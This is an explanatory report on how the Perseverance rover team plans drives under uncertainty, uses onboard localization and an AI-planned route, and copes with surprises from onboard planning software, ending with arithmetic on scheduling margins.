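FAME also covers "cross cueing", in which one satellite's detection prompts another to observe. This makes forecasting harder because the number of triggers for each satellite also depends on what other satellites detect. A volcanic eruption could prompt many satellites to take large images at once and compete for the same ground stations. Even if each satellite stayed within its own data budget, the group might have more data to send than the stations could receive.

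## How do rover teams plan the next day without knowing where a drive will end?

A team can set aside energy and data for a picture of an unknown rock, but it cannot safely lower a robotic arm onto ground that nobody has seen. A drive therefore leaves more open for the next plan than most other activities do. Perseverance's planners need to know several things about how it ended:

| What the team needs to know | Why |
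|---|---|
| Position | To plan a route around hazards marked on the orbital map |
| Tilt, and whether all six wheels are on the ground | To confirm that the rover is stable |
| Heading | To point the antenna at Earth and predict how sunlight will warm the motors |
| What the nearby ground looks like | To pick targets and a safe path for the first few meters |
| Battery charge | To decide how much work the next plan can include |
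| The shape of the ground within reach of the arm | To keep the arm and its instruments from hitting anything |

In *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues describe how an analyst reviews the latest drive at the start of each planning shift and decides whether it is safe to continue. The analyst checks for faults, unstable wheels and nearby hazards. The rover sends pictures of the ground around its wheels and in the likely direction of the next drive at the highest priority. Details of how it chose its path can arrive later, because trouble in the middle of a drive matters less if the drive ended well.

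Arm work needs the most precise information. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* that the arm presses the drill against a rock with 350 newtons of force to grind a flat patch. PIXL, the X-ray instrument, then has to sit about 2.5 centimeters from the surface. The team always looks at new images between these two steps because grinding can break a rock in unexpected ways.

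The team used to spend an extra planning cycle taking close-up pictures before grinding, which reduced the sideways error it allowed for in placing the arm from 29 millimeters to about 11. It now usually skips the close-ups and allows for 17 millimeters when an error would only spoil the observation. This allowance is smaller than 29 because the team accepts a 13% chance of a larger error instead of 0.3%, not because the arm is more accurate. The team keeps the 0.3% limit for anything that could damage the hardware.

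A planned capability called "Go and Hover" could let the arm's instruments study the ground after an autonomous drive, before anyone on Earth has checked that ground. Layoffs at JPL in February 2024 temporarily stopped work on the capability.

### Stopping place, estimated position and finishing time

Before a drive, the team can't be sure where the rover will stop, how accurate its position estimate will be, or when it will finish. These uncertainties are separate. A rover may stop 100 meters short of its goal with an exact position estimate, or it may calculate that it has reached the goal when it is actually 10 meters away.

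Planners can be more certain about where a drive will end if they accept less certainty about when it will end, or the reverse. Suppose a rover covers 60 to 100 meters an hour, depending on the terrain. If its goal is a rock 150 meters away, the team knows where the drive should end, but the drive could take from an hour and a half to two and a half hours. If the rover instead drives for exactly three hours, the team knows when it will stop, but the rover could end up 180 to 300 meters from where it started.

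Most of Perseverance's long drives have a fixed time limit and use AutoNav, software that finds a way around obstacles between waypoints set by people on Earth. Verma and colleagues explain that an AutoNav drive normally ends when its time runs out, because the drivers want the rover to go as far as it can.

The rover estimates its position with visual odometry. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rover takes stereo images about once a meter, finds the same features in successive images, and calculates how far it has moved. Each calculation has a small error, and the errors add up.

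*Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a 655.8-meter drive that Perseverance made on a single set of instructions over sols 717 to 719. The uncertainty in the rover's position grew from zero to 32.92 meters, or about 5% of the distance. A 159-meter drive in February 2026 produced an uncertainty of 8.4 meters, also about 5%. If the errors were independent and partly canceled out, the uncertainty would grow only with the square root of distance, and scaling up from the shorter drive would give about 17 meters after 656 meters, not 33.

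The uncertainty is an allowance for possible error, and the actual error can be smaller. After the 159-meter drive, a comparison with an orbital map moved the rover's estimated position by only 1.27 meters. The allowance was cautious in this case, but the rover has to act on it because the true error is unknown during the drive.

### Setting limits on a drive

Drivers mark the orbital map with keep-in zones, which are safe, and keep-out zones, which are dangerous. AutoNav can measure the shape of the ground but can't detect hazards such as soft sand, so people have to mark them. Drivers also give each waypoint a tolerance, so the rover only has to reach a small region instead of an exact point.

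The rover can't be sure where it is in relation to these zones. As its position becomes less certain, the flight software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones. If a corridor between two keep-out zones is *W* meters wide and the uncertainty is *u* meters, the software has to allow for an error in either direction, which leaves a width of about

*W* − 2*u*.

If *u* is 5% of the distance driven, a 40-meter corridor shrinks to 20 meters after a 200-meter drive and to zero after 400 meters, even before subtracting the rover's width.

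This happened on sol 385, when Perseverance had to pass between two crater rims on the third day of a weekend plan. It had driven about 470 meters since the plan began, and the enlarged keep-out zones blocked the way, so it stopped after only 14 meters that sol. Rankin's team say the planners had expected the early stop because they knew how wide the corridor was and how quickly the uncertainty would grow.

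The software also stops a drive if the rover tilts too far, turns outside its permitted range of headings or slips too much. Slip is the share of the wheels' motion that doesn't move the rover forward. On sol 548, Perseverance set out on a 200-meter drive but stopped after 20 meters at a sandy ripple because its slip reached 65.5%, above the limit of 60%. It had crossed the same ripple four months earlier with much less slip. The team raised the limits, and the rover got across on its third attempt.

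By sol 562, 148 of Perseverance's 169 drives had succeeded and 15 had ended in unexpected faults, according to Verma and colleagues. But a drive can succeed without reaching a particular place, because running out of time is a normal way to finish. The 88% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the team could have predicted where the rover would stop.

Relaxing one limit can expose the rover to another cause of early stops. When Perseverance began climbing toward the rim of Jezero Crater in August 2024, its first two uphill drives stopped short, mainly because AutoNav could not plan a path over such steep ground. The team raised AutoNav's tilt limit from 20 to 24 degrees, and these stops ended. Soon afterward, excessive slip cut short four out of five drives.

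Drivers can also plan the whole path themselves, but only as far as they can see safely in the images. They did this for two months in 2024, when the terrain was too difficult for AutoNav. Verma, Maimone and colleagues report these distances:

| How the rover drove | Number of drives | Average distance per sol | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along paths planned by people in difficult terrain | 35 | 43 meters | 23 meters |
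| With AutoNav | 143 | 130 meters | 81 meters |

Drive distances varied much less in meters when people planned the path, but only slightly less relative to the average distance. The drives were also in different terrain, so the comparison doesn't show that human planning made the distances more consistent.

Communication and daylight also limit when the rover can drive. The rover generally has to stand still during a radio pass, and the Sun must be high enough to stay out of the navigation cameras' view. In the long-distance campaign of 2022, these limits and the time needed to warm the motors kept planned driving to 4.25 hours a sol or less.

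The direction the rover faces when it parks also affects the next day's plan. Part of the rover may block its signal to Earth, so AutoNav can look for a stopping place with room to turn safely to a better heading. On sols 1002 and 1226, drivers chose a final heading that would let the morning sun warm the drive motors before the next plan. Heading can change by several hours when the motors stop needing heat, so choosing it makes the next drive's start time easier to control, even if its starting position is uncertain.

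### When the results arrive too late

The team usually has at most one chance to send commands each sol, or Martian day. Sols are slightly longer than Earth days, so the results of a drive sometimes reach Earth after the planning shift has ended. The mission calls planning periods "restricted" when this happens.

If drivers need the results of one drive before they can plan the next, the rover can drive only every other sol. Over ten restricted sols, a rover that covers 200 meters per drive would travel 1,000 meters instead of 2,000.

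The team can use the sols in between for observations that don't depend on exactly where the rover has parked, such as measuring the weather, filming clouds or taking a panorama. It can also use AEGIS, which selects rocks to observe automatically. Scientists who want to study a particular rock up close with the arm have to wait for the images.

A fault can delay a rover longer than late data can. On sol 390, a software bug reset Perseverance's computer during the first drive of a weekend plan, which canceled the drives on the next two sols. The team then spent one sol restoring information the rover had lost and another taking the pictures it needed to plan a drive. Driving resumed on sol 395.

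### The Rapid Traverse campaign

That reset interrupted Rapid Traverse, a campaign in March and April 2022 to reach an ancient river delta as quickly as possible. The team could take a direct route of 2.4 kilometers through sand ripples and rocky outcrops, or a 4.8-kilometer route around them. It chose the longer route because it expected AutoNav to cover 200 to 250 meters per sol there, but less than 50 on many sols of the direct route. At 50 meters per sol, the direct route would have taken 48 drives.

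Rankin and colleagues report that the team planned 27 drives over 31 sols, and the rover carried out 24 of them, covering 5,063 meters. A problem with a ground tool kept the team from sending one of the other three, and the sol 390 reset canceled two. The rover also did not drive on two restricted sols.

Before the campaign, planners forecast 22 drives, averaging 218 meters of progress along the route. The campaign took 24 drives, averaging 201 meters. Rankin's team attributes the difference to the reset and to a detour for the rover's ground-penetrating radar. The forecast for the whole campaign was quite accurate, although individual drives ranged from 14 to 298 meters.

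The time allowed for each drive explains much of this range. In 21 of the 24 drives, the rover traveled within 8% of 71 meters per planned hour. The exceptions were the drive interrupted by the reset, the one that stopped at the narrow corridor, and a short drive in which setup and cleanup took up a larger share of the time. This rate was calculated from the same campaign's results, so it fits them better than planners could have expected beforehand. The planners had also picked a route that suited AutoNav. On such ground, a team can estimate how far the rover will go from the time allowed, but a single fault can make the estimate useless.

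The team was less successful at forecasting how much data the rover would collect. A 200-meter drive produces more than 250 megabytes of navigation images, but many members expected less data than usual because the rover was doing little science. The engineering images that the team kept filled the rover's storage faster than the rover could send them to Earth. From sol 395, the team kept one in seven pairs of these images instead of one in five.

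### Planning a drive from an unknown start

In a plan that covers several sols, only the first drive has a known starting point. Drivers can use images of the ground to guide the rover over about the first 30 meters. After that, they rely on AutoNav and set waypoints up to about 120 meters apart.

For Rapid Traverse, they wrote a single route long enough to keep the rover busy for the whole plan. The rover stores the number of the leg it is on in a variable that survives when the computer shuts down. The next sol's drive reads this number and continues from there. Suppose the waypoints are 120, 240, 360 and 480 meters along the route:

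| Where the first drive stops | Leg number stored | Where the rover heads on the next sol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 1 | The waypoint at 120 meters |
| 205 meters | 2 | The waypoint at 240 meters |
| 298 meters | 3 | The waypoint at 360 meters |

The same commands work in all three cases. On sols 404 and 405, Perseverance used this method to drive 528.7 meters in a two-sol plan.

The team also developed a version called Opportunistic Extension for restricted planning periods. The drivers send the previous drive's commands again, with more waypoints at the end. The rover skips the legs it has already finished and carries on. When the drivers planned sol 408, they had received no data from sol 407. The rover might have been anywhere from the start to the goal, or well off the path after avoiding an obstacle. By the next shift, they had the results from sol 407 but not sol 408, and they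 extended the route once more. Perseverance drove 699.9 meters over the three sols.

Rankin's team estimate that these extensions can make operations almost twice as efficient during restricted periods. If a fault ends a drive, the flight software limits the risk by blocking further driving commands until the fault is cleared. Drivers can have the rover clear expected faults, such as running out of time, but an unexpected fault should leave it parked until people have reviewed the data.

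The method makes the next drive possible, but it doesn't make the end of that drive easier to predict. If the rover covers 180 to 300 meters each sol, it will be 360 to 600 meters along the route after two sols and 540 to 900 after three, so the team can't plan to study a particular rock at the end. The rover's position also becomes less certain with each drive, so after several sols the team has to stop and find it on the map again.

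### Drives under the onboard planner

With the onboard planner, nearly all AutoNav drives have started earlier than they would have under the old master sequence, and the team can often set a slightly later cutoff. Verma, Maimone and colleagues say these changes add tens of meters to an average drive and have added as much as 75 meters to a single drive.

A flexible start also widens the range of possible stopping places. During Rapid Traverse, the rover averaged about 80 meters an hour while driving. At that speed, if the cutoff time stays the same, an hour's uncertainty in the start time creates about 80 meters of uncertainty in the stopping place.

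The planner can also prevent a delay from ruining the rest of the sol. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year, part of the arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than the models predicted. Under the master sequence, the arm would have tried to move too soon and caused a fault. The planner waited, so both the arm activity and a later drive went ahead. The drive started later than forecast, but the team didn't have to spend two planning cycles recovering from a fault.

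Plans have usually ended with more battery charge than the team needed. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans up to September 2024, 35 ended with the battery more than 90% charged and only one with less than 80%. The team hopes to use more of this energy by letting AutoNav drives continue until the measured charge falls to a set limit. The team would then know the minimum charge to expect, but the distance driven would depend on how much energy the rover had used earlier in the plan.

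Verma's team calculate that a rover driving this way could cover well over a kilometer in a weekend, but the range of possible outcomes is wide. In the plan for a long weekend drive that began on sol 1003, Perseverance had enough time to drive nearly 800 meters over two sols, but a fault stopped it before AutoNav started.

### Finding the rover's position from orbit

On a long drive, the rover's position would become very uncertain if it had to wait for people to find it on the map. After each drive, experts on Earth compare a panorama from the rover with images from an orbiter, then send the corrected position with the next plan. This can take a day or more.

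Perseverance can now find its own position after a drive. The rover takes five pairs of stereo images covering the full circle around it, combines them into a view from above, and looks for the best match on an orbital map stored on board (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*). In tests on panoramas from 264 earlier stops, its position estimates were an average of 0.36 meters from the positions people had found, and 99% were within 0.93 meters.

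The software runs on a processor that the rover had used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but lacks their protection against radiation. Some of its memory had become unreliable, so the rover runs the calculation at least twice and accepts the result only if two runs agree closely.

The first complete success came on February 2, 2026, after the 159-meter drive. The first run failed because of a corrupted image, but the next two gave identical positions. The rover corrected its position estimate and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 meters to 1.5. It succeeded again two weeks later, after a 36-meter drive, and corrected the estimate by 35 centimeters.

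The team plans to use the software once a sol, after all driving has finished. Suppose the rover had done this during its 656-meter drive over three sols and had covered the same distance each sol. The uncertainty would have started each sol at 1.5 meters, grown by 5% of the distance driven, and peaked at about 12 meters instead of 33. A 40-meter corridor would still have had about 15 meters of usable width at the end of each sol's drive.

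JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) suggests that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without instructions from Earth. In practice, the onboard map still has to cover the route, and the rover can still run into steep slopes, deep sand or a fault. The rover can now locate itself to within a couple of meters, but that doesn't let the team predict where it will stop. If it uses this ability to keep driving for more sols, the team may be less certain of its stopping place before the downlink arrives.

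In February 2026, the longest drive without human review was still the 699.9 meters from Rapid Traverse, and the team was still integrating the new software into its daily planning. By October, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometers in total, a record for driving on any world beyond Earth (Gough, 2026, *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*).

### Routes planned with Claude

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that in December 2025 engineers used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to choose waypoints for two drives. Claude worked on Earth, before the team sent the rover its commands. It analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route.

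Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-meter segments, criticized its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the mission's programming language.

The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's simulator, a "digital twin" of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. They used the simulation to predict the rover's positions along the route and look for hazards. The drivers made only minor changes. In one place, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route there.

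Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10, following waypoints planned by AI. The team could simulate and review these fixed waypoints before uplink, so the AI planning added no new uncertainty during the drives. The rover's stopping place depended on the same factors as on any other AutoNav drive, such as slip, obstacles and the time available. JPL published a map of the planned and actual routes for the second drive, but neither JPL nor Anthropic gives the distance between the predicted and actual stopping places.

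The engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time it takes to plan a route. If so, the team could wait longer for the results of the previous drive before planning the next one. On days when those results arrive only slightly too late, this might let the drivers plan from the rover's actual position instead of a range of possible ones.

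## Why do autonomous spacecraft surprise their operators?

An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its operators did not expect, or the absence of one they did expect. The term comes from research on airline cockpits, including Sarter, Woods and Billings's *Automation surprises* (1997). For example, an airliner on autopilot may fly past the point where its pilots expected it to start descending. This can happen even when the equipment is working as its designers intended, because the pilots' mental model, the understanding they use to predict what the system will do, is faulty.

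Woods and Sarter (1998) draw on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They find that surprises are most likely when an automated system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users have gaps in their mental models of it, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Pilots usually noticed a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, rather than from their displays, and by then there could be too little time to recover.

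Woods and Sarter attribute automation surprises to poor coordination between people and machines, rather than to "human error" or "over-automation". A field study, *Models of Automation surprise*, supports a similar view. It compared a model based on individual thinking with one in which people and equipment make sense of a situation together, and the second fitted the data well. If this view is right, reducing surprises may require changing the displays and the automation as well as retraining operators.

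Engineers can also look for surprises in advance. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes both the real system and the operator's mental model as sets of states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker then searches for scenarios in which the two behave differently. In the earlier four-activity plan, an operator might assume that a shorter drive can never make the planner drop an optional activity. A search through the possible drive lengths would find that an 85-minute drive leaves room for the cloud movie, but after an 84-minute drive the planner replaces the movie with rock measurements. Someone first has to write down what operators believe, which Rushby suggests taking from experts or training materials.

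### Surprises that arrive hours later

Perseverance's operators face all the conditions that Woods and Sarter list. The onboard planner acts hours after anyone last sent it instructions, few people know its rules in detail, and feedback comes only during radio passes. Operators cannot take over the controls, and instead of asking "What is it doing now?" as pilots do, they have to ask afterward what the planner did and why.

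Operators have more time to think than pilots. A rover in trouble usually stops and waits, so the team can study the telemetry and run simulations before sending new commands. But Castano and colleagues point out in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that a spacecraft flying past a planet cannot stop, and that a slow response to a fault could end the mission.

The delay also creates a problem that pilots don't have. If the downlink is late, the team may send the next plan before learning that the last one didn't go as expected. Even when the data arrive on time, the team has to explain any surprise and plan the next sol in the same shift of about six hours. Woods and Sarter describe a similar problem in the cockpit, where automation needs the most attention when the crew is busiest.

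### What Perseverance's operators did not expect

Activities usually start as early as their windows allow. Hazelrig and colleagues say that experienced operators may be surprised by how "dumb" the planner is, since they might expect it to save energy by keeping heating and time awake to a minimum.

The surprise comes from a default setting. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that if nobody gives an activity a preferred start time, the scheduler uses the opening of the activity's window. Perseverance's team does not use preferred times. If a camera may start work at any time from 09:00 to 14:00, the planner will usually pick 09:00, even if the camera needs much less heating at noon. An operator who expects a noon start wrongly assumes that the planner compares how much energy different start times would require.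 Hazelrig's team recommend giving people a ground tool that finds energy-saving start times within the activities' windows.

A rover with a nearly full battery can also stay awake with nothing to do, which may surprise an operator who doesn't know why. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and Waldram explains that the planner keeps the computer on to stop the charge from passing its limit of 99.999%. The rover could instead divert the extra power into resistors, which Waldram notes would leave the battery with more charge than staying awake does.

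Heating has been harder to explain. Hidden workarounds in the software can make the rover seem to break the laws of physics, and they can use up more than its entire margin. Suppose an operator correctly calculates that a motor needs 40 minutes of heating and allows an hour, leaving a margin of 20 minutes. If hidden rules use up 25 minutes, the activity will not fit, because the operator's model of the software doesn't include those rules.

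Hazelrig and colleagues say such failures can shake experienced operators' confidence because the causes are less obvious than a simple command error and harder to work around. They describe a "sense of helplessness" that people tolerate only because the planner's benefits are so large.

### The anomaly reports

The mission filed 159 anomaly reports between October 2023, when the onboard planner took over, and early 2025. Waldram links 25 of them, or about 16%, to Simple Planner, the mission's name for the onboard planner together with its ground tools and procedures. His count is broad and includes anything that was new compared with the old way of working.

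Only six of the 25 involved activity failures. Over the 257 plans that the rover had run by January 29, 2025, that is about one for every 43 plans. In some cases the planner could not schedule an activity at the expected time but was still able to schedule it. Waldram divides the causes as follows, with the halves presumably standing for a shared cause:

| Cause | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the heating data prepared for the planner | 3.5 |
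| Flight software | 1.5 |
| A ground tool process | 1 |

The heating data came from new scripts and procedures that were not fully automatic, so people had to review the results by hand and could make mistakes. In one of the software cases, the planner failed to schedule an activity, only partly because of the flight software. In the other, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, through a radio link from an orbiter, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file.

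Three-quarters of the failures came from work done on the ground, and operators could not have prevented them just by learning the planner's rules better. Remote Agent's first surprise in flight arose in a similar way, because its file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground.

Waldram also lists contributing causes such as inconsistent power models, and quirks that the team came to accept. These reports do not measure how often the planner surprised people. An activity that ran two hours early without causing trouble might have puzzled several operators and never led to a report.

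### When several different days are all normal

With an onboard planner, operators can no longer compare the telemetry with a single prediction, because small differences in the spacecraft's state can lead to very different but valid plans for the day. In *Operations for Autonomy*, Rossi, Verma and colleagues at JPL (2023) report that the test for normal behavior has to change from "nominal" to "in family", meaning that the behavior resembles one of the expected outcomes. Operators instinctively compare predictions with measurements, but now they also have to work out which predictions are relevant.

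Operators need a separate range of acceptable values for each decision the spacecraft might make, because a single wide range can hide problems. Suppose simulations show two ways a rover could spend its morning. If it finishes its drive early and sleeps, its battery should be 60% to 64% charged at noon. If it uses the time for an extra observation, the charge should be 46% to 50%. A reading of 55% is near the middle of the overall range, but it fits neither case and needs explaining. A reading of 48% is normal if the rover made the observation but a warning sign if it slept.

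Operators therefore need to know what the rover did before they can judge its health. Rossi and colleagues found that once a team has reconstructed the sequence of events, onboard autonomy does not directly affect much of the remaining analysis. A power engineer, for example, can then check the battery against the activities that ran.

Replanning can also hide a slowly failing part. Perseverance's planner avoided a fault on sol 1250 by waiting for the arm to warm up, and Hazelrig and colleagues say flexible scheduling prevented several "nuisance faults" during the Martian winter. But faults also warn operators of problems, and a planner that keeps avoiding faults can remove that warning.

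A weakening heater might gradually lengthen the drive motors' warm-up from 40 minutes to an hour. Each drive would start a little later and still end at its cutoff, so the rover would record a success every time. At 80 meters an hour, the full 20-minute delay shortens a drive by about 27 meters. Perseverance's AutoNav distance varied with a standard deviation of 81 meters per sol, so nobody is likely to notice the loss from distance alone. The team could catch it by comparing each warm-up with the time a healthy heater would need at the same temperature.

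Some failures leave even less evidence. Castano and colleagues imagine a spacecraft that searches for plumes erupting from Neptune's moon Triton and reports none. There may be no plumes, or the detector may have the wrong settings. Sending every image to Earth to check would take too much radio time, so they propose software that uses the results of many searches to estimate how likely each explanation is.

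For example, suppose a plume is active during 30% of searches and a working detector finds 90% of active plumes, so it should report a plume in 27% of searches. If the team initially believes there is a 5% chance that a fault has left the detector unable to find plumes, one search without a detection raises that to only 6.7%. A working detector has a 4.3% chance of finding nothing in ten independent searches, so ten searches without a detection raise the probability of a fault to 55%. But if plumes are active in only 10% of searches, the same ten results raise it to only 12%. Scientists can therefore use this method to reveal a hidden fault only if they have a good idea of how common plumes are.

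### The Neptune study

JPL tested how people might work with such a spacecraft by staging part of an imaginary mission to Neptune and Triton. Castano and colleagues recruited four people who worked on JPL flight projects and two members of the research team who already knew the scenario.

The study lasted three days. On the first day, participants chose what to observe. On the second, they examined simulations and approved a plan. On the third, they used the downlink to work out what the spacecraft had done. A facilitator operated click-through mock-ups of the tools at the participants' request. The researchers recorded the conversations, collected written responses in journals, and grouped the comments by theme.

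The story began with the discovery of an unexpected plume on Triton. Participants wanted to look at it again, but this conflicted with planned observations, and the plume might have disappeared before the second look. They told the spacecraft to photograph the plume only if the onboard software confirmed it was still active.

Adding the plume reduced the likelihood of one scientist's existing observation from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that this compromised the observation, even though it would probably still happen. The group discussed several compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. A traditional plan would have either included the observation or left it out. Here the team had to accept a 30% chance that it would be missing from the downlink, which could surprise anyone who remembered only that it was "in the plan".

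The participants first saw rough predictions, then more detailed ones based on 10,000 simulated outcomes. They had been negotiating on the assumption that the spacecraft could not make all three observations they wanted. The detailed results showed a 2% chance that it could. One scientist said a real team might have spent "a month of arguing" before finding this out.

Far fewer simulations would probably have revealed the possibility earlier. An outcome with a 2% chance has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 simulations, but only an 18% chance in ten. The researchers concluded that the early screens should include more simulation results. People could then discuss the unlikely outcome from the start and perhaps look for ways to make it more likely.

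For the third day, the researchers added a camera reset to the story. The spacecraft photographed the new plume, but of the features already planned, it captured only the lower-priority one. This could easily look as if the planner had ignored its instructions. Participants compared the telemetry with groups of similar simulated outcomes to understand what had happened. One engineer said that, while the team waited for the full data, these groups could also suggest what the planner had chosen.

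Castano and colleagues report that participants generally completed their tasks, but they describe the findings as preliminary. The study had no comparison group using ordinary tools, covered one fairly simple plan and one cycle of planning and analysis, and relied on comments instead of measured error rates. A facilitator who knew the tools also helped participants. The study shows what people ask for and argue about, but not whether the tools would prevent surprises on a real mission.

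In 2023, Castano and colleagues reported that a multi-day exercise covering several flybys had "largely validated" the tools and that operators could interpret the software's decisions confidently. A count of correct interpretations would be stronger evidence, because people with a faulty mental model may also feel confident. Perseverance's operators have far more practice; according to Chien, they had used the onboard planner for more than 400 plans by December 2025.

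### Explaining why an activity is missing

When a scheduler puts an activity in the wrong place, users can often see which constraint they forgot. An activity that the scheduler leaves out is harder to explain, because several constraints may have combined to exclude it. JPL built a program called Crosscheck to explain such omissions in schedules made by Copilot, Perseverance's ground scheduler.

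Agrawal and colleagues explain that Crosscheck can search the priority order for the point at which the missing activity stopped fitting, because the scheduler places activities in that order and never moves them during a run. Crosscheck first tries scheduling the activity after only the first half of the higher-priority ones. If the activity fits, the obstacle comes later in the order, and if not, it comes earlier. Crosscheck keeps halving the remaining possibilities until it finds the earliest obstacle, which takes only four trial schedules when there are 15 higher-priority activities.

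It then looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. Suppose some pictures have these constraints:

- They must start between 11:00 and 13:00.
- They must wait for a drive that ends at 12:00.
- They cannot run during a radio pass from 12:00 to 13:10.

Any two of these leave some possible start times, but all three leave none. Crosscheck would show the conflict, and the team could widen the window or move the drive earlier. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never needed to look beyond groups of three.

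If energy is the problem, Crosscheck lists everything that used energy before a chosen time, with the largest amounts first. In one example, warming the drive motors used the most, about 232 watt-hours, followed by warming the arm at 162. A planner who had looked only at the science activities would have missed both. The list can mislead because it includes energy used before the battery was last full, which cannot have caused a later shortage.

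The evidence for Crosscheck comes from weekly sessions in which future users made plans and diagnosed failures. Their feedback was positive, and the program's notes alone were usually enough for them to tell what to change. But terms such as "valid intervals" confused people without a background in scheduling, and the developers expected new users to need more training. The developers reported no controlled comparison with people working without Crosscheck. The tool also helps with only one kind of question. Operators can use it to find out why the pictures are missing, but to understand a 09:00 start they still have to know the planner's default.

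*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations helped people judge the plans of planners built on large language models more accurately, but had little effect on how much they trusted the planner. Letting the planner refine its plans showed signs of raising trust without making people's judgments more accurate. That would be a problem for a mission team, because people who trust a planner without understanding it are likely to be surprised more often.

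Crosscheck also depends on a list of named activities and constraints. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that explanations of this general type do not carry over to software that plans a path through continuous, uncertain motion. Such software may compare thousands of slightly different routes, with no single broken rule to explain why it rejected one.

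### Showing what the rover did

Perseverance's team makes an as-run plan from each downlink. Rossi and colleagues designed a more detailed display that also shows the schedules the onboard planner considered. Operators can play back the schedule changes, compare predicted and actual resources, and see which tasks ran. The display uses event records that the spacecraft already sends, so it needs no new flight software.

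A second display, the Downlink Inspector, shows why the planner put a task at a particular time. It lists the task's priority, the order in which the planner placed tasks, and the times each constraint allowed. Rossi's team found that people mean different things by "why", so one explanation will not suit everyone. A scientist may want to know which observation displaced another, while a power engineer may want to know why the battery was low.

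These displays give operators the feedback that Woods and Sarter found lacking in cockpits. The evidence for them comes mostly from design studies, although JPL planned to use that work on CADRE, its team of small lunar rovers. Perseverance's operators have used as-run plans daily since the planner came into use, but nobody has published how many misunderstandings the plans prevent.

### Specialists and training

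For the first six months or so, onboard-planner specialists called OBP Chairs joined each Perseverance shift and worked on both uplink and downlink. They advised their colleagues, checked the new products and made the as-run plans. Waldram says the role was always meant to be temporary, and other engineers took over its duties.

Rossi and colleagues recommend a similar role, the "autonomy engineer", for future missions. Someone who knows both what the team asked for and how the planner works can recognize a strange but correct response more quickly. Experience with Perseverance suggests that a team can eventually manage without a separate specialist, at least when the planner's choices are tightly limited.

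In July 2023, more than 150 staff took a training course with more than ten hours of material, including a session on anomalies. Between April and September, smaller groups practiced planning with the new ground tools and switching back to the old system. The August rehearsal with the test rover met every objective Waldram lists except heating that continued across a handover between plans, which it met only in part. This was a hint of the trouble on Mars, where heating proved to be the main cause of the activity failures.

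The mission never had to abandon the planner, but it is unclear how much the training or the specialists helped, because the mission introduced them alongside new tools and a staged release that kept the planner's early choices simple.

Training also has limits. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they did not have enough time to teach new systems. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that pilots must know how the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are, but do not need to know the engineering details. Perseverance's operators similarly need to know that the planner reads the rover's state before each run, controls timing and optional activities, and places activities by priority without searching for the most efficient schedule.

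Hazelrig and colleagues found that a simple idea took one seminar to teach, but a complex one also needed new software to reduce the workload. They call training everyone to protect activities from slow warm-ups by hand a "nightmare", so the planning program now adds its early-wakeup helper activities automatically.

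## What does predictability cost?

Operators make a rover's timeline predictable by giving each activity more time, heat and energy than it will probably need. When nothing goes wrong, the rover leaves most of that reserve unused. How much it wastes depends on how cautious the estimates are and whether activities can share their reserves.

### How margins add up

Suppose a rover has five activities to run one after another. Their durations are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A normally distributed duration stays below its average plus 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time, so each activity needs a margin of about 23 minutes to have a 99% chance of finishing within its own block. The five margins total about 116 minutes.

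If each activity can start as soon as the previous one ends, all five can share a single margin at the end. Early finishes then offset late ones. The standard deviation of the total is

√(5 × 10²) ≈ 22.4 minutes,

so a shared margin of 2.33 × 22.4, or about 52 minutes, gives the whole series a 99% chance of finishing on time.

| | Separate margins | Shared margin |
|---|---|---|
| Total margin | 116 minutes | 52 minutes |
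| Time reserved for all the work | 416 minutes | 352 minutes |
| Chance that each activity fits its own block | 99% | No separate blocks |
| Chance that all the work fits | 95% | 99% |
| Start of the fifth activity | Exactly 333 minutes in | 201 to 279 minutes in, on 95% of sols |

The 95% in the table is 0.99⁵, the chance that none of the five activities overruns its block. To raise it to 99%, the team would need about 144 minutes of separate margins. The shared margin is much smaller, but with it the team no longer knows exactly when the later activities will start.

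The difference grows with the number of activities, because separate margins increase in proportion to that number while a shared margin increases only with its square root. For 20 activities like these, separate margins total 465 minutes and a shared margin is 104 minutes.

Sharing a margin helps less if the same cause, such as a cold morning, slows several activities at once. If every pair of durations has a correlation of 0.25, the shared margin rises from 52 minutes to 74. If all five durations rise and fall together, it reaches 116 minutes and sharing saves no time.

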